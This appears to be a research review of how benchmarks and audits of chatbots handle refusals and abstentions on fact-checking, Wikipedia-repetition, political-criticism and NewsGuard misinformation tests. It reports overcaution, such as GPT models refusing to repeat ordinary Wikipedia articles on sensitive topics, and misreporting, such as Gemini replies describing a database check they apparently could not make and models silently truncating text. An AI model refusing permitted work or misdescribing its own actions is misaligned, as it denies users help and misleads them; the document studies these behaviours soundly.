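DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They added "Not enough information" to the site's six ratings and left that label out of their average scores, because no claim has it as the correct answer. All 6,137 claims remain in the totals, so an abstention on a true claim apparently still counts as a true claim missed, and the averages don't seem to be answered-only scores.

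The published scores fit this reading. When OpenAI's o1 received summaries of relevant fact-checks, its precision (how often a rating was right when the model used it) was 0.98, but its recall (the share of claims with that rating that it found) was 0.86. A gap of that size would be hard to produce unless the model had withheld a rating on roughly a tenth of the claims, which lowers recall but not precision.

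DeVerna and colleagues treated technical failures differently. If a claim produced repeated API errors in any model, they dropped it for all models to keep the comparison fair, which removed 16 of 6,153 claims. To test whether abstentions were justified, they also checked whether the summaries supplied to the models included the right fact-check. It was included for 97 percent of claims, and when it was missing, the models often gave a rating anyway. They don't report how often models abstained without summaries, which is the figure most comparable with FactSpan's.

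Some researchers see a missing answer as a good sign. *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) asked three commercial models to support or rebut political statements by citing news headlines. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash left out the headline or its source in 1,575 of 1,920 replies. The researchers excluded these replies from their citation analysis but called them arguably positive, since the model was at least not inventing a source. Of the 344 citations Gemini did give, 322 resembled no headline the researchers could find. Almost all of its citations were therefore unreliable, but at most 17 percent of its replies contained an unreliable one.

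*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests the advice that models give to the public, counts both refusals and admissions of ignorance as abstentions and excludes them from its later scoring steps. The later scores therefore cover only the questions a model answered, and the abstention category doesn't separate refusals from a lack of knowledge.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) handle this more carefully in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They built a fact-checking system around a small model with public weights and recorded operational failures, such as malformed replies or timeouts, separately from abstentions. Both count as wrong if the claim has a definite answer, but readers can see how many of each there were.

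They also traced where the abstentions came from. In one set of tests, the system answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and the model had all the reference evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model abstained on 15 and gave a definite verdict on 18, which the system's validation rules then replaced. In one case, the model correctly reasoned that a claim about Labor Day was false but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The rules found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A count of final labels would wrongly record this error and the software's change as caution by the model.

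### Whether newer models still withhold verdicts

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the limited evidence from 2026 suggests that newer commercial models almost always give a verdict when asked for one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested three of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models and three of Google's Gemini 3 models on lottery numbers, basketball scores, stock-market closing values and pop-chart positions from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they asked the model to supply the answer, and separately asked it whether a correct version and an altered version were right.

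Four of the six models declined some of the questions that required them to supply an answer, mostly where they were likely to be wrong. None declined to say whether a given answer was correct. This contrasts sharply with GPT-4o's 43 percent, but the tests were very different. The six models' prompt allowed only "True" or "False", and a wrong verdict on an old lottery draw would not offend anyone. The result doesn't show how these models would respond to a disputed claim about a politician.

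*Beyond Benchmarks*, published in 2026 by the fact-checking company Lenz with university co-authors, comes closer to that case. It asked five leading models to rate 1,000 claims, which users had submitted to the company's platform, on a five-point scale from true to false. All five models returned a usable verdict on 997 of them, so refusals and filter blocks must have been very rare on these claims. However, the scale seems not to have included "no verdict", so it remains unknown how often a current model would choose that label if a prompt offered it.

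Answering every time can be less accurate than abstaining, as two examples from Davidson and colleagues' tests show. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, could supply almost none of the facts and declined most of the lottery questions. Yet it never declined to verify an answer, and its verdicts were right only 39 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. Some Gemini replies described checking a database, although the researchers believe the models had no access to one.

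## Refusals to repeat Wikipedia articles on social issues

The missing verdicts in FactSpan are hard to interpret because a model may give no verdict either because it lacks the knowledge or as a precaution. AI Watchman, an auditing system that Dai and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, largely rules out lack of knowledge. It gives a model a Wikipedia article and asks it to repeat the text, which requires no knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of these requests, and its successor GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. DeepSeek, a Chinese model with public weights that the researchers used through the company's API, refused 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese.

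### What the audit asked for

Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories and searched Wikipedia for about ten pages on each topic. This gave them 3,121 articles, which they also machine-translated into Chinese for DeepSeek. They used a fixed version of each article so that later edits could not affect the results. Each prompt consisted of "repeat after me:" followed by the article.

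The system queried the models about every two weeks. Once a week it also ran the same articles through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that labels text as violent, sexual, hateful and so on. A full run has 3,774 items, presumably because some articles belong to several topics.

Repeating an encyclopedia article is a good test of over-refusal because the right answer is known and the user already has the text. OpenAI's rules also favoured compliance. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" among the ways a model might improperly steer a user. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the rules also let a model transform restricted material that the user supplies, unless it is sexual content involving minors. Most of the OpenAI models' refusals were therefore probably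 over-refusals even in the strict sense. DeepSeek's are harder to classify because Chinese law may have required many of them.

The test is less informative about fact-checking. The model doesn't have to judge a claim, and the text is mostly true. The prompt gives no purpose, whereas a fact-checker can explain why they are asking. The articles are also long, with a median of about 19,000 characters, and a model may refuse to copy that much text but agree to check one sentence from it. The refusal rates could therefore be higher or lower than those for fact-checking on the same subjects.

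### How the models differed

| System | Refused or flagged, all items | Refused or flagged, Chinese sensitive topics | Articles with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |
| Moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |

The last column counts articles that a system refused or flagged on some dates but not on others. DeepSeek refused nearly a third of the articles on subjects such as censorship in China. It was very consistent, and its total in English stayed between 94 and 98 items in every complete run. GPT-5 refused few articles but was inconsistent. It changed its response on 62 articles, more than the 44 items it refused in the highest of the three runs listed in the paper.

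GPT-4.1 most often refused to repeat articles about American political figures, especially Joe Biden, followed by Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. GPT-5's refusals most often concerned politics and government, religion, and the social effects of technology.

The refusal rate fell from 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1 to 1.2 percent for GPT-5, which Dai and colleagues take as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. However, 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. If those shares apply to the overall rates, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2 percent of items for reasons other than length and GPT-5 about 1.1 percent. Nearly all of the drop would then come from fewer refusals to copy long texts, with almost no change in refusals to handle sensitive ones.

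The published rates also leave out some failures. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", so they did not count replies that summarised the article, cut parts of it or stopped halfway without saying so. They found such replies increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5. They also did not count cases where DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China".

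### The four stated reasons

Dai and colleagues sorted the models' explanations for refusing into four groups, and some replies gave more than one kind. The reason a model gives may not be what caused it to refuse.

GPT-4.1 declined to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing its "extraordinary length and complexity" and also calling the passage "sensitive". The article was longer than 97 percent of the collection, but the researchers found more than 380 instances in which the model had repeated a longer one. When a model cited length, the researchers tried again with only the first 19,000 characters, and it sometimes gave the same excuse.

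GPT-5 refused on content policy grounds to repeat the article "Ethnic stereotype", because it contains "derogatory stereotypes about protected groups". It offered a neutral summary instead. The article describes stereotypes to explain them, so refusing to repeat it confuses mentioning a stereotype with using one.

GPT-5 refused to repeat the article "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, because the allegations "could be defamatory". Some replies from the GPT models cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences permit copying with attribution.

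GPT-5 refused to repeat the Wikipedia article "Tech bro", which has a section on the political influence of technology executives and their alignment with Trump. Its reply objected to "specific, recent claims about real people and events that I can't verify" and added that the model tried not to spread potentially false information.

Refusals on grounds of misinformation matter most for fact-checking. Dai and colleagues found them most often in GPT-5, typically when an article covered recent developments, allegations against a public figure, or events after the model's knowledge cut-off. One GPT reply described events from 2024 and 2025 as "future events". But the models repeated many other articles about public figures and recent events without objection, so none of these features reliably produced a refusal.

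These replies are refusals, although they are worded like abstentions. The model had all it needed to repeat the text, and nobody had asked it to verify anything.

Recent, unverified claims about real people are also what fact-checkers work on. If GPT-5 reacted the same way when asked to check such a claim, its coverage of a benchmark would fall first on the newest items. Those items are the most informative because a model can't have memorised the published verdicts during training. GPT-5's answered-only score would then come mainly from older claims.

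There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Dai and colleagues don't say how many refusals cited misinformation, and GPT-5 refused only 44 items for any reason in that highest run. The reply about the Weinstein effect also included an offer to "help fact-check specific claims using reputable sources". The offer doesn't show that the model would complete the task, but it suggests that a request to check an allegation might succeed where a request to repeat it fails. Running the same articles with both requests would test this.

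### Whether OpenAI's filter agreed with its models

The moderation endpoint mostly flagged different content from what the models refused to repeat. Violence accounted for 81.5 percent of the endpoint's flags, and the label was applied broadly enough to cover an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, an article on human rights in Turkmenistan, and many descriptions of police dramas. The article category it flagged most often was Chinese sensitive topics, which GPT-5 almost never refused.

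Dai and colleagues compare the systems by category and don't report how often they objected to the same article, but the totals limit how much the systems could have agreed. At the start of September 2025, the endpoint flagged 90 items and GPT-5 refused 44, so GPT-5 raised no explicit objection to at least 46 of the flagged items. GPT-4.1 refused 194 items in the same week, including at least 104 that the endpoint had not flagged.

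A researcher therefore can't use the endpoint to predict which benchmark items a model will refuse, or use the model's refusals to predict what a filter will flag. The endpoint's results also depend on its version. An older version, whose results the researchers date to July 2024, flagged 12 of the 3,774 items, while the version they tested from June 2025 flagged 90. The change of version presumably explains most of the endpoint's inconsistent results in the table, since the number of flagged items hardly changed afterwards.

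### Two unannounced changes

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure during the war in Gaza. They also note that neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter, and suggest that OpenAI might have been trying out a policy on one model.

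The evidence for this is weak. Each topic has only about ten articles, so the rise is roughly four articles. The run on 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 items, and if some of the missing items concerned Israel, the starting figure is based on even fewer articles. The researchers did not rerun these prompts to measure random variation. They also don't report the reasons given in these refusals, which may have been about length, as most of GPT-4.1's refusals were.

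The second case is stronger. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from zero to 20 percent, which means that it refused two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". It cited "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". About a week later GPT-4.1's rate for the category reached 30 percent. The researchers then sent several articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

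| Article | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts at "Abortion", GPT-4.1 neither complied nor explicitly refused. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" is the most informative. If the model had always refused that article three times in four, the chance of no refusals in three earlier runs would be only about 1 in 64, assuming that the article was in all three runs and that each attempt was independent. This supports Dai and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4.1 probably became stricter about abortion. They report no such reruns for GPT-5, which changed first.

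The auditors link the change in GPT-5's refusal rate to a Texas bill against mailing abortion medication, which state legislators debated and passed that same week. The timing fits, but the stated reason for the refusals was medical detail, not the law. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that the refusal rate returned to its earlier level a week later. A company worried about the bill would have had more reason for caution after it passed. Metaxa, who also worked on the audit, and Engler write that such data cannot prove a causal link.

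Coincidences are also easy to find in data like this. With 421 topics and several systems, some lines on the charts will jump in most weeks. Because the topics came from a list of public concerns, there will often be a news event that looks like a plausible cause. A better test would specify the topics and dates in advance, repeat each prompt many times before and after the event, and check whether unrelated topics changed too.

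### Why benchmark runs need dates

The same model's coverage changed over time, whatever the cause. Between two complete runs, on 15 August and 2 September, GPT-5's refusals rose from 29 items to 44. That increase barely affects an average over 3,774 items, but changes in refusals can have a large effect in a category of ten items, such as the articles on Israel's image, where GPT-4.1's coverage fell from 80 to 40 percent in two weeks. Two teams testing GPT-4.1, one in August and the other in September, could have ranked it differently on that topic without either making a mistake.

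Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, found similar instability in a task closer to fact-checking. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a statement that used evolutionary biology to defend ethnic nationalism. In November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 attempts on its website but always rated the statement 25 through the API. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 of 20 API requests that month and 3 of 20 in February 2026, a difference small enough to be chance. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused none.

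The researchers left refusals out of their averages, which gave GPT-5.1 Chat a mean of 17.5 in November, the fourth lowest of the 19 versions they tested through the API. Its refusals included the explanation that the statement lacked scientific support, so each could reasonably count as a rating of zero. That would lower the mean to about 12 and make GPT-5.1 Chat the most sceptical model. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response to the statement, but a low rating with the same explanation would be more useful to a fact-checker.

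A benchmark report should give the date of each run, the exact version of the model, and whether the researchers used the API or the website. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) found that both ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more heavily on their websites than through their APIs, so API results may understate how much moderation ordinary users encounter.

Studies should also date their method of detecting refusals. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologise less in refusals than they used to. A program that looks for "I'm sorry" could therefore report a fall in refusals when only the wording had changed.

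Repeating the runs would show which changes are real, but one run cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. A cheaper approach is to run everything once and repeat only the items whose results have changed, along with some that haven't.

### Refusals to criticise governments

Newer models still refuse some political requests, and whether they refuse can depend heavily on the country concerned. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a body of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026, including one from Meta. It chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it named four targets, such as the head of government or the ruling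 party.

The researchers used seven requests: two for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for text justifying or satirising violence. They sent each request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address and with the providers' adjustable filters switched off. Technical failures removed 476 of the 14,000 attempts.

The models refused 14 percent of the requests for criticism of the permissive governments and 34 percent of those for the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

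| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Some of the stated reasons were inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying at least once that it couldn't criticise any political leader in this way, but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which did not apply to a user in Australia. The Oversight Board says it cannot tell whether such patterns come from the training data, later safety training or deliberate restrictions.

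The Board tested the underlying models through APIs rather than the apps that most people use, although *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the results as the behaviour of chatbots. The Board's refusal rates aren't comparable with AI Watchman's, because the Board also counted a flyer that praised its target, or an even-handed reply to a yes-or-no question, as a refusal.

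Writing a protest flyer is advocacy, and a model that refuses to write one may still check a claim about the same government. The opinion questions are closer to a fact-checker's verdict, and the models refused 41 percent of them for both groups of countries. When they did respond, they more often answered that people should support the permissive governments and that there were no good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often because protesting would be risky. These results exclude refusals, so models that rarely refused, such as Llama 4 Maverick and the two DeepSeek models, influenced them most.

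## NewsGuard's audits, where a refusal counts as failure or as safety

In July 2024, NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, followed several one-off tests with a monthly audit of how popular chatbots handle false news claims. It counted a refusal as a failure in the monthly audits, but as a reply free of misinformation in a separate audit of Russian propaganda that year. The chatbots declined nearly a third of the monthly prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, so they did somewhat better over that year if refusals count as failures, but much worse if refusals count as free of misinformation.

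### How the audit works

Each monthly audit uses ten claims from NewsGuard's database of falsehoods spreading online. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts put each claim to each chatbot in three ways. A neutral prompt asks about the claim without taking a side. A leading prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for more details. A malicious prompt is meant to make the chatbot produce misinformation, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around its safeguards. That makes 30 replies per chatbot, or 300 for a panel of ten.

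The analysts then sort the replies into debunks, repeats and non-responses. A debunk refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation. A repeat presents the claim as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution. A non-response does neither. NewsGuard's "fail rate" is the combined share of repeats and non-responses.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing services to AI companies and licenses its database to them. It has also launched its own news chatbot, which it promotes by pointing to other chatbots' errors. Its counts are still useful, and it offers the prompts to researchers on request, but the headlines need checking against the counts.

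### Two headlines from one table

The 2024 figures below come from NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), and the 2025 figures come from its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). The last row is calculated from the others.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 0% |
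| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Fail rate (repeats plus non-responses) | 49% | 35% |
| Repeats among replies that took a position | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard's headline is correct, since 35 is nearly twice 18, but it would have been just as correct to report that chatbots now debunk more falsehoods, or that their fail rate had dropped by more than a quarter. The press release that NewsGuard (2025) issued the same day has the subheading "average fail rate doubles", although the text reports that the broader fail rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. The subheading uses the old name, "fail rate", for a new measure that counts only repeated falsehoods.

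Class FM's *Garbage in, garbage out* mistakenly gave the fail rate for September 2024, 38.33 percent, as the non-response rate. The non-response rate was 20.33 percent.

The last row of the table helps show how much of the 17-point rise came from answering more prompts and how much from being wrong more often. If the chatbots of August 2024 had answered every prompt, and had been wrong as often as they were when they took a position, they would have repeated 26 percent of the claims. On that assumption, answering more prompts accounts for about 8 points of the rise and being wrong more often for about 9. The declined prompts may well have been harder than the rest, and if so, answering more prompts accounts for a larger share.

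Whether the chatbots improved overall depends on how much worse a repeat is than a non-response. The penalty used earlier for GPT-4o's missing verdicts also works here, with a debunk earning one point, a non-response earning nothing and a repeat losing *c* points. Per hundred prompts, the chatbots scored 51 − 18*c* in 2024 and 65 − 35*c* in 2025. The scores are equal when *c* is about 0.8. If repeating a falsehood does at least as much harm as debunking one does good, the 2024 chatbots were better, though at *c* = 1 they lead by only 33 points to 30.

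### The audit that counted refusals as safe

Shortly before the monthly audits began, NewsGuard tested the same ten chatbots on false stories from a network of 167 websites posing as local news outlets. A former Florida deputy sheriff had set up the network after fleeing to Moscow. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that of 570 replies, 152 repeated the story outright, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, 245 debunked it and 144 were refusals. NewsGuard counted the refusals and debunks together as 389 replies that contained no misinformation.

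The first monthly audit, which NewsGuard (2024) published that July, used different claims and found 90 repeats, 88 non-responses and 122 debunks in 300 replies. Applying each rule to both audits gives nearly identical results:

| Rule | Russian stories | First monthly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeats count as failures | 32% | 30% |
| Repeats and refusals or non-responses count as failures | 57% | 59% |
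| Repeats among replies that took a position | 42% | 42% |

NewsGuard's own figures were 32 percent for the Russian stories and a fail rate of 59 percent for July. A reader comparing them would have thought that chatbots had become almost twice as unreliable within weeks, although their behaviour had hardly differed.

Counting refusals as safe makes sense when measuring whether chatbots spread propaganda, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss a hoax doesn't spread it. But a refusal also doesn't tell a reader who has seen the hoax whether it is true, so this scoring is less suited to measuring whether chatbots help such readers.

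The rule can also affect how a single chatbot compares with its rivals. Wang, Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’*, tested the new Chinese chatbot with the prompts from the December 2024 audit. DeepSeek repeated 30 percent of the claims, gave no answer to 53 percent and debunked 17 percent, which tied it for tenth place out of 11. NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the ten other chatbots repeated 40 percent of the claims on average. DeepSeek was therefore better than average on repeats alone, the measure NewsGuard put in its headline eight months later. It was worse than average if only replies that took a position count, because 9 of its 14 such replies (64 percent) repeated the claim, against 51 percent for the others. Its exact rank under these other rules is unknown because NewsGuard usually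 didn't name the chatbots behind its scores at the time (Fortune, 2025).

### Whether the chatbots couldn't answer or wouldn't

NewsGuard gives two examples of a non-response: "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" and "I cannot provide an answer to this question". The first is an abstention, and the second could be an abstention or a refusal. The published totals don't separate abstentions from refusals.

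DeepSeek probably gave most of its non-answers because it lacked the information. The Decoder pointed out that NewsGuard had tested it without internet access and that, by the chatbot's own account, its information ended in October 2023. It could hardly have known about a hoax from December 2024. When a prompt asked neutrally whether such a claim was true, admitting ignorance was the right reply, but NewsGuard's rule counted it as a failure.

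The other chatbots are harder to judge. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, companies in 2024 had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics, and not to respond when they didn't "know" the answer. The first claim looks exaggerated, at least for these prompts, since the chatbots took a position on 69 percent of them in August 2024. NewsGuard likewise mentions data cut-offs and a reluctance to discuss sensitive topics, but doesn't estimate how common each was.

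Some non-responses may instead have been refusals to write a hoax. A third of the prompts were malicious, or 100 in August 2024, when the chatbots gave about 93 non-responses. The totals alone don't rule out that all of these were such refusals. NewsGuard's description of the replies makes that very unlikely, but a breakdown by prompt type would show how many were.

The fall in non-responses to zero is a little odd if the audit still included malicious prompts. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* lists a 10 percent rate of false claims for Anthropic's Claude in August 2025, or 3 replies out of 30. With no non-responses, Claude must have given replies that counted as debunks to at least seven of its ten malicious prompts. It presumably declined to write the hoax and explained what was false about it. If chatbots increasingly explained their refusals in this way, some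 of the fall in non-responses reflects fuller refusals rather than greater willingness to do what the prompt asked.

### Whether web search explains the change

NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots gained access to live web search, so they no longer had to decline questions about recent events, but they also began to draw on unreliable websites, some of which propagandists had created to influence them. The explanation for the fall in refusals is convincing, since a chatbot that can look up last week's news has much less reason to cite a cut-off date.

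The evidence for the second half is weaker, as nine of the audits show. The table includes NewsGuard's results for September, October and November 2024, June 2025 (Talbot and Olson, *AI False Claims Monitor*, 2025) and July 2025 (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025).

| Audit | Repeats | Non-responses | Debunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
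| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| October 2024 | 25% | 22% | 54% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Non-responses fell fairly steadily, but repeats went up and down. Repeats peaked in December 2024, when chatbots still declined more than a fifth of the prompts. Between August and September 2024, non-responses fell by about 11 percentage points and debunks rose by the same amount, while repeats stayed at 18 percent.

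The choice of month matters even more. From July 2024 to July 2025, repeats fell from 30 to 20 percent and non-responses from 29 to 5 percent. Had NewsGuard published its anniversary report one month earlier, it could have reported that chatbots were repeating a third fewer falsehoods. By August, repeats had risen 15 points while non-responses had fallen only 5, so debunks had fallen by at least 10 points. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots in July and 10 in August, but dropping one chatbot could not have caused so large a change.

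Differences between the claims are a more likely cause of such swings. NewsGuard itself often explains a good or bad month this way. September's claims concerned prominent topics that many websites had already debunked, and July 2025 had little breaking news. In June 2025, by contrast, a war between Israel and Iran had just begun. Talbot and Olson describe a false claim that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six of the 11 chatbots repeated it when asked a neutral question, and established newspapers had repeated it too. Each claim accounts for a tenth of an audit's replies, so two or three claims that nearly every chatbot repeats could raise the repeat rate by about as much as it rose between the two Augusts.

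This also reduces the effective sample size. The 30 replies about one claim are not independent, so for a comparison between months the sample is closer to ten than to 300. Chance is therefore harder to rule out as the explanation for a difference between 18 and 35 percent, which would be far too large for chance in two samples of 300 independent replies.

The results for individual chatbots also fit the web-search explanation poorly. Euronews (2025) reported that Perplexity's rate of false claims rose from zero in August 2024 to 46 percent a year later, while the rate for Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37 percent. Perplexity had been a search product from the start, so the arrival of web search can't explain the change. The websites it found may have become less reliable, or the new claims may have been harder for it. Axios gives Gemini's rate as 7 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2025, an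 increase of only three bad replies, from two to five out of 30.

### Whether all three prompts should count alike

Some critics have objected that leading and malicious prompts are designed to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that this is "a feature, not a bug", because real people approach chatbots with false assumptions or bad intentions. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but it doesn't justify giving each prompt type a third of the weight, since people who want to write propaganda surely send far less than a third of all questions about the news. It also doesn't justify scoring a refusal the same way for every type.

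A chatbot that debunked every claim when asked a neutral or leading question but refused every malicious prompt would have a fail rate of 33 percent in NewsGuard's audits, though few people would object to its behaviour. By contrast, tests made up only of malicious prompts treat refusal as the desired result.

Refusing to answer a leading question leaves the user believing its premise, so it is reasonable to count the refusal as a failure, although confirming the premise would be worse. In one of its later tests, for example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. When the question is neutral, declining to look at available reliable reports is a failure, but if none existed yet, saying so is a good answer.

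The effect of mixing the prompts is visible in an audit of voice assistants by Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*. They put 20 claims in all three forms to ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+. ChatGPT repeated the claim in 13 of its 60 replies and Gemini in 14. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* gives the rate for neutral prompts as 5 percent for each. Blachez and colleagues put the rates for malicious prompts at 45 and 50 percent, though their article disagrees with itself about which belongs to which assistant. The combined counts are the same either way:

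| Prompt | Repeats by ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live together |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Leading | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Malicious | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| All three | 27 of 120 (23%) |

Without the malicious prompts, the overall rate would be 10 percent.

Alexa+ "declined every time" and received a fail rate of 0 percent. The researchers had a category for non-responses but evidently left it out of the fail rate, returning to the rule used in the Russian audit. They add that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, and those replies would count as debunks. They don't report how often it declined without explaining, so its fail rate could have been well above zero under the rule used in the monthly audits.

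### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard now publishes its general audit quarterly. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time. The public page for *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) lists the chatbots but gives no results. Neither page gives a non-response rate. NewsGuard's list of its reports describes the monthly audits from March to July 2025 as measuring how often chatbots repeat false claims "or decline to provide an answer", but describes the later ones only as measuring repeats, so it is unclear whether non-responses have stayed at zero.

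NewsGuard has also begun to report malicious prompts separately, which is an improvement but makes comparisons with earlier years harder. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims. With neutral and leading prompts only, the chatbots repeated 24 percent of the claims in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. The English figure isn't comparable with the 35 percent of August 2025, which includes malicious prompts. If the 2025 chatbots repeated false claims in response to malicious prompts as often as the two voice assistants did, their rate on the other prompts would have been about 29 percent, and most of the apparent improvement would disappear.

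Lin and Blachez also quote a refusal by Inflection's chatbot, which was asked in English to write a post about a banquet that never took place. It replied, "I can't create content that misrepresents events or spreads unverified claims." The old monthly audits would have counted that sensible reply as a non-response, and therefore a failure, unless the chatbot had also refuted the story. A month later, Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots "failed to debunk" such claims 53 percent of the time. Taken literally, that phrase includes non-responses, so the 53 percent figure may not be comparable with the rates at which chatbots repeated false claims either.

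NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard that July. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude), all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked about three quarters of the stories. This is close to what Lin and Blachez found in English, if few of the remaining replies in their study were non-responses.

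NPR had no category for refusals. It checked whether a reply began with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, whether it analysed the premise or sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other counted as "muddled", which was also a failure. A bare refusal would meet none of the criteria, so it would score the same as a reply that fully endorsed the propaganda. NPR doesn't mention any refusals, so this probably had little effect on the results, but the same scheme would have penalised the chatbots of 2024 heavily for refusing.

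The muddled category is more useful for replies with caveats. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never reported it. Only in the sixth paragraph did it add that it could find no official confirmation. Google objected that many of the replies NPR counted as failures contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

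NPR also examined the AI summaries that appear above search results, where coverage is again a problem. Microsoft's Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed to debunk the story. After NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, Bing no longer produced summaries for them. If NPR repeated the test and scored only the summaries that appeared, Bing's result would improve sharply even though it had not debunked any more stories.

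## Requests to write false posts, where refusing can be right

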